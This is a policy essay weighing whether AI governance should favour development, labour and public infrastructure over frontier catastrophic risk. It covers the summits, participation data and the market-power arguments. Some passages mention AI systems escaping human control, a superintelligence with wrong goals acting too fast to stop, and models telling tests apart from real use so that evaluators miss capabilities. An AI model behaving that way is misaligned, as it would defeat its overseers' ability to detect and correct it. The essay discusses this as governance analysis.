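# Should AI governance put development, labour and public infrastructure before catastrophic risk from frontier models?

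## The question and the framings in dispute

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments through which societies try to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It grew fast after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments have since held a series of summits, set up institutes that test models and created two United Nations bodies, but they have not agreed on the main purpose of this work.

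Some officials, researchers and company executives focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a handful of companies make. They worry about catastrophic risk, the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm such as mass casualties, the collapse of critical systems or the loss of human control over AI. Others focus on poverty and unequal access, work, the ownership of computers and data, or AI's effects on the economy. Many of them speak for the Global South, meaning low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America (some authors prefer "Global Majority").

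The question of whether development, labour and public infrastructure should come before catastrophic risk contains at least three separate questions, and people who think they disagree are often answering different ones.

### What a framing does

In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely used definition of framing, which Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces. He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ..." to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news, in which journalists treated foreign civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

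A framing also affects who takes part in policymaking. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) imagines a case in which everyone takes "AI safety" to mean only preventing catastrophic harm from future systems. Funders would then automatically rank research on present harms lower, and politicians deliberating about safety would leave out the experts who know most about those harms. A real example is the recommendation in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) for a core track on the safety of advanced AI, which would mainly involve major AI companies and the countries with significant capabilities in developing it. Those participants make sense if the problem is how companies build frontier models, but they would be an odd choice if the problem were access to computing power.

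### Five framings and what their holders ask for

The frontier-risk framing is the view that AI governance should first prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Its best-known demand is a single sentence that leading AI scientists and chief executives signed in May 2023, calling for the prevention of human extinction by AI to be "a global priority", like the prevention of pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) extends the nuclear comparison to institutions, setting out AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

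People who hold the development framing want AI governance to prioritise helping poorer countries gain access to AI and benefit from it. They typically ask for money. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund for AI and put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. The fund would support skills, data, model development and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). Even $1 billion is less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023.

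Under the labour framing, AI governance should first protect workers, both those who build AI systems and those whose jobs AI changes. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day, some of them horrific, often with little or no counselling. Proper pay and mental-health care for these workers are straightforward labour demands.

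The public-infrastructure framing is the view that public bodies should supply or govern computing power, data and models as shared facilities. Anne Bouverot, who headed the French AI summit of 2025, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. She also wanted a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing, so her proposals extend beyond this framing.

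The remaining framing, the economic-system framing, holds that governments should govern AI through its effects on production, markets, ownership and the distribution of income. Its supporters' obvious demand is antitrust enforcement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a policy Delphi, a survey that puts questions to experts over several rounds, on the future of European AI governance. The experts put transparency, fairness and trustworthiness first, followed by safety evaluation of advanced models, regulation of computing power and antitrust policy. The same experts wanted both a frontier-risk measure and an economic-system measure, and did not seem to see a contradiction.

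Writers often treat development, labour and public infrastructure as a single alternative to frontier risk, though these aims can conflict. The grouping has some basis. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji (2026) describe it in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, lists both unemployment and the gap in access to AI as structural risks. But Anthony and colleagues describe a conflict for a government that wants Google or Microsoft to open a research hub. Courting the investment may undercut a long-term plan for digital infrastructure under local control, and ministers may hold back rules that protect the public for fear of driving the investor away.

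Development, labour and public infrastructure can conflict, so anyone who wants to put all three ahead of catastrophic risk still has to say which comes first when they do. A government might attract a data-labelling contractor by promising light labour rules. The country would gain jobs and export income, which is development on most measures, but the workers would lose protection. Or a ministry might accept cheap cloud computing from a foreign company, which would give its researchers access this year but weaken the case for a public data centre.

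### Priority: where the next dollar goes

The question of priority is which problem should get the next unit of money or attention. Ranking problems by how bad they are does not settle this, because the worst problem may not be the one where more effort would achieve most. A person can believe that extinction would be the worst thing AI could cause and still send the next dollar to content moderators, because nobody can say how another dollar of safety research would help. Someone else can believe that poverty does far more harm today and still fund model testing, because so few people do it.

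Much of the criticism from the Global South disputes this ranking without denying the danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that policymakers should not play down existential risk entirely, but objects to treating it as the most important risk when misinformation has already done damage in Kenya and elsewhere.

### Rivalry: whether the agendas compete at all

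The priority question matters much less if money and attention for one AI problem do not come at the expense of another. The crowding-out claim is that they do. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* made this claim, urging readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild this "Distraction Argument" premise by premise. Talk of existential risk, the argument goes, has four effects:

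- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they press for self-regulation;
- it lets companies turn public debate towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet.

If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. They attribute the investment boom more to ChatGPT than to fear, and point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. But they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to reduce an extinction risk.

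Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so readers may want to check the paper's reasoning rather than rely on its conclusion. The comparison is the weak point, because Swoboda and colleagues show that attention to present harms held steady or grew alongside talk of extinction, but not how much it would have grown without that talk.

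Hoes and Gilardi got closer to a causal answer in 2024 with three survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The treatment groups read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and rated those harms as more likely.

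One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the effect fell just short of the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

Headlines of this kind probably do not make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. But a survey respondent can worry about two things at once, while a ministry with a handful of AI specialists has to divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted, and leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and expertise. The two concerns seem likely to compete where a resource is fixed, such as the hours of a summit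 or the time of the few officials who understand model evaluation. Whether they compete for money depends on whether the donor's budget can grow.

A single plan can include both agendas. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), the NYU Center on International Cooperation drafted a roadmap that combines a common framework for evaluating frontier models with equitable access and technical capability across regions. Governments might not fund both parts of such a plan.

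### Legitimacy: who may decide

*Democratising AI* (2023) describes legitimacy as acceptance that a decision-making process was fair and well considered, which does not require everyone to agree with the result. A group of experts could therefore choose the correct priority without having the right to choose it for everyone else. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more specific, saying that the kind of body that adopts the rules, and the source of its authority to do so, may matter a great deal.

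At present that body is often a company. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" of principles for its Claude models, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that this kind of transparency is not democratic authorisation.

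*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues on grounds of feasibility that the United States should concentrate on governing frontier AI at home. It finds no current path to a global regime and says that enforcing one might require surveillance of AI use everywhere, which would be hard to reconcile with national sovereignty.

Those who prioritise development usually argue that poorer countries must take part wherever governments make the rules. Narayanan and Danish (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, call equitable inclusion of the Global South across governance processes key to making AI work for sustainable development. But people can support inclusion without putting development before catastrophic risk. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), which is about governance focused on global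 catastrophic risk, argues for including Global South countries in any multilateral conversation about AI, because countries such as India may one day build highly capable systems and because excluding them would anger many citizens of rich countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also combines a safety agenda with diverse participation in setting agendas and rules.

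The UN advisory body adds a practical reason. If governments ever agree on red lines for AI, they will need global buy-in to enforce them.

A person can consistently give the frontier-risk answer on priority and the development answer on legitimacy. But when the advisory body surveyed experts on AI risks, respondents from the Western group of countries perceived those risks differently from everyone else. Countries that gain a seat may use it to reorder the agenda, and anyone who gives both answers has to be willing to be outvoted on priority.

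### Who has taken part so far

The most quoted evidence on participation comes from the same advisory body, whose 39 members, according to the United Nations, came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. In 2024 they took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN system and counted which countries were party to each:

- the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies (2019);
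- the G20 AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023);
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024).

Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none. Most of the remaining 68 had joined only one or two.

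| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The count measures formal endorsement by national governments, so membership of the European Union or the African Union is not enough for a country to be counted. It gives equal weight to taking part in treaty negotiations and signing a summit declaration. It therefore does not show who wrote the drafts or attended meetings regularly, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously.

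The choice of texts partly explains the figure of seven. One text is a statement by G7 ministers, so a country outside the G7 could hardly have been party to all seven. The figure of 118 is harder to explain this way, although closed clubs also contribute to it. In draft slides, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI added that the 118 included nine of the top 60 AI nations, so not all of the 118 lack a significant AI sector.

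The advisory body left out regional initiatives and the UN's own instruments, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted. The figures also exclude companies, trade unions and campaign groups. The World Economic Forum, in *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025), wrote that just seven countries are parties to "all the current significant global AI governance initiatives". This is an overstatement, because the sample covered seven initiatives, all from outside the UN.

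The advisory body expected its analysis to become outdated within months, and it has. Sengupta (2026) records the main changes in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*. The Global Partnership on AI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, the Council of Europe's convention became the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025.

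The declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit had 91 endorsers within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and 92 by Sengupta's count in March. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* lists Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Sri Lanka and Tanzania among them, none of which belongs to the G7, the G20, the OECD or the Council of Europe. Including the New Delhi declaration in the count would lower the 118, perhaps substantially. Subtracting the number of endorsers from 118 would not give the new figure, because the endorsers include international organisations and many countries that had already signed something else.

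## The Bletchley Park summit and the case for putting catastrophic risk first

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The summit is the standard example of governments framing AI governance around frontier risk, although the text they agreed covers more than that.

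### What the governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The UK government's list, published with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the United States, China and India, three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile). New Zealand joined in October 2024.

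The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI as general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could cause harm. Its signatories were concerned about deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" only once and never mentions "extinction".

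The signatories also called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important", and they welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. The Bletchley Declaration mentions employment only once, in a list of areas where AI is already in use, and does not mention workers.

The governments made different commitments on each of these concerns. Their agenda for further work has two items, a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and national policies to deal with them, including tools for safety testing. For bias and the other everyday harms, they pointed to work in existing forums. They welcomed work on development but committed no money, set no deadline and named no responsible body. Someone who puts development first could have signed the declaration in good conscience without securing any concrete commitment on it.

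The second day had a shorter guest list. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China, India and all the countries of Africa and Latin America were absent. The group agreed that governments and companies should work together to test new models before and after release, and said it would look to support testing capacity in developing countries.

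Critics sometimes credit the summit with more than this. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, an essay on the summit series from a Global South perspective, says the participants agreed that models "must be proven to be safe before they are deployed". Neither the declaration nor the second-day statement contains that rule, which is far stricter than anything in either text.

### What came of it by 2026

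On the second day of the summit, the United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test models and research their safety. Other governments copied the idea. By early 2025, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a network of such institutes and their equivalents included nine countries, among them Kenya, and the EU's AI Office.

Access to models was a problem from the start, because the second-day statement gave the British institute no right to demand it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated a Politico report from April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet provided the pre-release access they had agreed to. The institute, which by 2026 was called the AI Security Institute, still exists and has taken on international work, such as helping to run the secretariat of the International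 AI Safety Report.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and firms from the United States and the Middle East, had made a set of safety commitments. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

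The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a company describes how it plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Bot Populi therefore overstates the case, as far as publication goes, in calling the Seoul commitments "empty promises that did not see the light of day". But holding back a finished model when the delay would help competitors is a harder part of the promise than publishing a framework, and the count of 12 does not measure whether companies would do it. Bengio and colleagues add that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

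The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a shared evidence base. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, which makes no policy recommendations. Every Bletchley signatory nominated someone for the report's advisory panel except the United States, which has most of the leading developers, though American academics took part as writers and advisers.

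The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept a chapter on labour markets but left out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They say the narrower scope complements other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, returned to some of the wider agenda in his foreword, writing that for the Global South safety depends on inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to compute and data is also essential.

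### Why start with catastrophe?

The declaration states a concern without arguing for it at length. The argument that advocates of the frontier-risk framing make has four steps.

**The harm may be irreversible.** Societies usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, as they did with cars and aircraft. This works only if people survive the accident with their institutions intact and can still change the technology. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* quotes a paper by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who warn that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". If they are right, a government that waits for the first disaster may be unable to act on what it learns.

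Catastrophic risk crosses borders. A country can ban a model and still suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic that someone prepared with it abroad. Prevention benefits everyone, so each government has a reason to let others pay for it, and the world spends too little. A country with no AI industry is just as exposed but has much less influence over the companies that build the models.

**Few developers cause the risk.** Ten companies attended the second day at Bletchley and 16 signed up in Seoul. Supervising a few dozen firms is far easier than supervising every employer that uses AI to screen job applicants. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and try to remove the safeguards.

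**Proponents argue that prevention must come early.** AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical account, explains their reasoning that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would respond too quickly and cleverly for anyone to stop it afterwards. A second argument does not depend on superintelligence. Governments need years to hire evaluators, agree on methods and pass laws, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

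Bengio and colleagues are more guarded about timing. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. This makes the problem look more urgent but spending on testing look less effective.

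The four steps give reasons to think the danger is serious and that governments will neglect it, but they include no estimate of what additional spending would achieve.

### An invented calculation

This example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of a real risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that destroys a tenth of the world's $110 trillion annual output. The loss would be $11 trillion, so the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $11 billion a year. A programme that cuts the chance by a tenth, to 0.9 in 1,000, is worth $1.1 billion a year.

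If the programme costs $100 million a year, it averts $11 of expected loss for every dollar spent, which looks like an excellent investment. But the result moves in proportion to the guessed probability:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss per year | Value of cutting the chance by a tenth | Loss averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $110 billion | $11 billion | $110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $11 billion | $1.1 billion | $11 |
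| 1 in 10,000 | $1.1 billion | $110 million | $1.10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $110 million | $11 million | $0.11 |

The same programme is a bargain in the top row and a waste of money in the bottom one. The assumption that it cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth is just as much of a guess, and being wrong about it by a factor of ten would distort the result just as much.

A second invented problem is fraud with cloned voices, which costs $5 billion a year, less than half the expected loss from catastrophe in the 1 in 1,000 case. Spending another $100 million a year on better checks by banks would halve that loss, saving $2.5 billion, or $25 per dollar spent. The next $100 million should go to the smaller problem, because the decision depends on how much loss each dollar averts rather than on the total loss. The frontier programme would avert more loss per dollar only if the yearly chance of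 catastrophe were higher than 1 in 440.

It is unclear whether the real figure is above or below 1 in 440. Advocates often cite a survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hoes and Gilardi also mention, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. The survey asked about a different and much worse outcome, but suppose we use the 5% anyway. Spread evenly over 20 years, it is about 1 in 390 a year, which favours the frontier programme, but over a century it is about 1 in 1,950 a year, which favours the fraud programme. The same survey answer can therefore support either choice, depending on the period assumed.

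The example also counts the loss for only one year, although an irreversible loss would continue, and it puts no separate value on lives. Including later losses or a value for lives would favour the frontier programme. On the other hand, measuring loss as a share of world product gives most weight to the countries that produce most, so a disaster that ruined several of the poorest countries might add little to the total. Someone who starts from the development framing could object to this measure whatever the numbers were.

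Spending money to reduce catastrophic risk may still be worthwhile, but any confident ranking of it above or below development, labour and public infrastructure relies on numbers that nobody has measured.

### Objections at the time

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data (a campaign for community influence over data), the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories included the International Trade Union Confederation, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and Mozilla.

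*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that critics called the Bletchley Park summit "a missed opportunity". They thought the agenda gave too much room to speculation about remote risks when algorithms were already getting people fired and unfairly profiling them for loans. They also objected to the guest list, because the companies that build frontier systems had a place in shaping the rules while "communities and workers most affected by AI" were on the margins.

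The record better supports the second complaint. The UK government described the summit's discussion as "broad and inclusive", but the second-day statement lists ten companies as participants and no union. The letter's complaint about the agenda came before the declaration, which did acknowledge several of the harms the letter names. The signatories would have been right to reply that those harms were only acknowledged.

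The letter's signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already made a similar argument, proposing ways the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. It is presented as a first step and does not estimate how large these effects are. If they are large, some spending on present harms should count as spending on catastrophic risk, and the choice between the two becomes less stark.

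Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a related objection in a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she argued that a harm can be existential for the person it happens to even if it doesn't threaten humanity. LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI* (2023) reports that she wanted safety policy to include bias, discrimination and disinformation as well as cyberattacks and bioweapons. She also took the large-scale dangers seriously, and Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) quotes her warning of cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before".

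Harris's question is a good one for anyone who uses the word "existential" to end the argument. A worker who loses a home after an automated dismissal may also suffer irreversible harm, and there are many such workers. But the frontier-risk argument concerns a different kind of irreversible harm, in which the society that could compensate the worker or change the law no longer functions. People can care about both, and Harris's government signed the Bletchley Declaration.

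### The evidence on crowding out

Critics still claim that talk of catastrophe pushes other issues aside. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that public debate about an AI escaping human control leaves out data ownership, resource extraction and the distribution of economic gains. It adds that licensing rules and thresholds based on computing power could protect established companies from smaller competitors. AlgorithmWatch says long-term risk narratives have influenced how resources have been allocated since 2023. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of existential risk must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, although it would not rule out catastrophe.

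The best direct test so far is a set of survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They recruited 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans through the survey platform Prolific between February and June 2024, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and lead texts in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

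In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.28 for existential harm. If worry about catastrophe crowded out other concerns, the rating for immediate harm should have fallen. In the third experiment, the effect on immediate harm shrank to 0.12 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. There was a hint of distraction in the second experiment, but the corresponding estimate in the third was a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

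This is decent evidence that discussion of long-term risks does not distract individuals from present harms, but it has limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every harm highly, because these questions did not require them to choose. All of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the experiments provide little evidence about opinion in, for example, Kenya or India. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

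Later work is consistent with this finding but does not repeat the test. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from message tests, that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, while concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, those warnings are unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from other issues. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that news coverage leans towards tangible social harms. Misinformation, for instance, features more in the news than in the research literature, where it ranks seventh among risk categories. This suggests that newspapers had not dropped present harms, although a study of coverage cannot show what they would have printed without the talk of catastrophe.

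At least one prominent critic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him admitting that he was "wrong about the distraction argument". He separates the claim that individuals get distracted from the claim that the coalitions lobbying for policy do, and thinks events have supported neither. As an example, he says that after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety and ethics camps often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to cooperate. This is one expert's reading of American politics, but he has a reason to prefer the opposite conclusion.

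### Why surveys do not settle budgets

Surveys of public concern cannot account for the limit on officials' time. A ministry might have ten AI specialists who check hiring software for discrimination. If the minister moved four of them to frontier-model testing after a summit, the ministry would check less software, even if public concern about discrimination rose that month.

Public opinion only loosely influences decisions like that one. Ministers also respond to allies, companies, security agencies and the promises they made at the last summit. The definition of safety also affects these decisions. Under the catastrophe-only definition that *What Is AI Safety?* imagines, an institute could justify a project on biased hiring tools only by showing that it reduced catastrophic risk. Such a project would rarely win approval, even if everyone at the institute cared about bias.

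A proper test would follow the same ministries and regulators over several years, recording their staff, budgets and enforcement before and after they took on frontier risk, and preferably compare them with similar bodies that did not. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor the later studies do this. It would be hard even with good records, because governments expanded their AI work for many reasons at once after ChatGPT's release.

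Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report and to further summits, and each offers a little evidence on whether catastrophic risk crowds out other subjects. The report's narrower scope is a sensible division of labour if the UN panel covers the dropped subjects well, and crowding out if it does not. The later summits went the other way and broadened their agenda, so if any topic lost ground there, it was frontier risk. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian government, put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, and the Paris summit added the future of work in 2025.

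### A two-track summit

That drift worried many people who had supported the original agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which dates from shortly before the Paris summit, proposes splitting the summits in two to protect the focus on advanced AI. Its many contributors include people from Oxford University, several policy institutes and Google DeepMind, and not all endorse every recommendation.

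Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI. Membership would depend on criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of talent and its regulation. The leading companies could attend as observers. In Track 2, a wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

The proposal would fill a gap, since other forums already discuss AI in general and none concentrates on the most capable systems. Small groups also agree more easily on something specific, and a clear scope can help, as it did with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If the goal is to agree on how to test a model before release, it makes sense to gather the governments that can order a developer to cooperate.

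The suggested membership is harder to defend. The memo names 15 countries and the European Union as possible members of Track 1. This group is wider than the one that met on the second day at Bletchley, adding China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. But it omits 13 of the 28 countries that agreed to the declaration, including all three from Africa and both from Latin America. The memo leaves out Kenya even though it lists Kenya as a member of the network of AI safety institutes.

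Track 1 members would also choose the hosts for the series, set its long-term agenda and form the committee that could propose countries for Track 2. Hosting would rotate between regions, but only Track 1 countries could bid, so on the suggested list Africa and Latin America would have no eligible host. Because Track 2 is about opportunities, a complaint like the unions' about automated dismissal would not obviously belong in either track.

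The memo acknowledges part of the problem, warning that a select group would probably lose some perceived legitimacy and saying that summit outcomes should address the needs of the Global South. But it gives countries outside Track 1 no way to make that happen. A modest fix would be to reserve seats for each region and let Track 2 countries put items on the Track 1 agenda, though this would slow the process somewhat.

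The claim that few developers cause the danger supports using a small group for technical work, such as sharing test results or agreeing on methods. A small group is harder to justify for deciding how much risk is tolerable, because the frontier-risk argument also includes the claim that the harm crosses borders. If it does, people in Nairobi and São Paulo would bear a risk that 15 governments and the European Union had accepted on their behalf.

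## AI as an economic system: the normal-technology and market-power arguments

People who put frontier risk first see the small number of leading AI developers as an advantage, because governments have few firms to supervise. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the technology industry, sees that small number as the problem. Its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech".

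Two months earlier, Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor had published a calmer account, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do so. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic new policies.

Both publications fit the economic-system framing, and Narayanan is listed among the people who contributed to or commented on *Artificial Power*. But the publications recommend quite different government policies.

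### From invention to economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often mistake progress in AI methods for progress in the economy. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and only then do firms, laws and habits change to make the most of them. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example and a measure for each stage:

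| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | Capable models are still unreliable | Studies of whether professionals work better with the product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning time, safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

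A method can be a long way from a working product. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

People also take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

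Changing whole organisations takes longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing buildings. The large gains came once they redesigned the buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

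The stages also slow each other down, because companies improve products by watching people use them. Developers of self-driving cars needed data from real roads to make the cars safer, but could not put many unsafe cars on the road to collect it. The process took more than two decades.

If AI's effects arrive this slowly, societies have time to respond. Nobody can predict most of these effects, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can have powerful AI, because it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society unprepared if the limits failed.

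They also rank inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power above catastrophe. They call a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements ruled out an impact. The distinction is useful, but it is also a reason to fund research into the risk rather than ignore it.

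### Who controls the inputs

Brennan and colleagues are less interested in how quickly AI has effects than in who benefits. Around 2012, researchers found they could greatly improve models by applying more data and computing power to existing algorithms. This suited the largest technology companies, which already had the data and computing power and quickly hired the people who knew how to use them.

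Newer firms then had to get these inputs from the incumbents. By 2025, Microsoft was backing OpenAI, while Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic. Larger firms also control most of the ways a start-up can reach customers. When the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take this as evidence that AI start-ups cannot grow without Big Tech's infrastructure.

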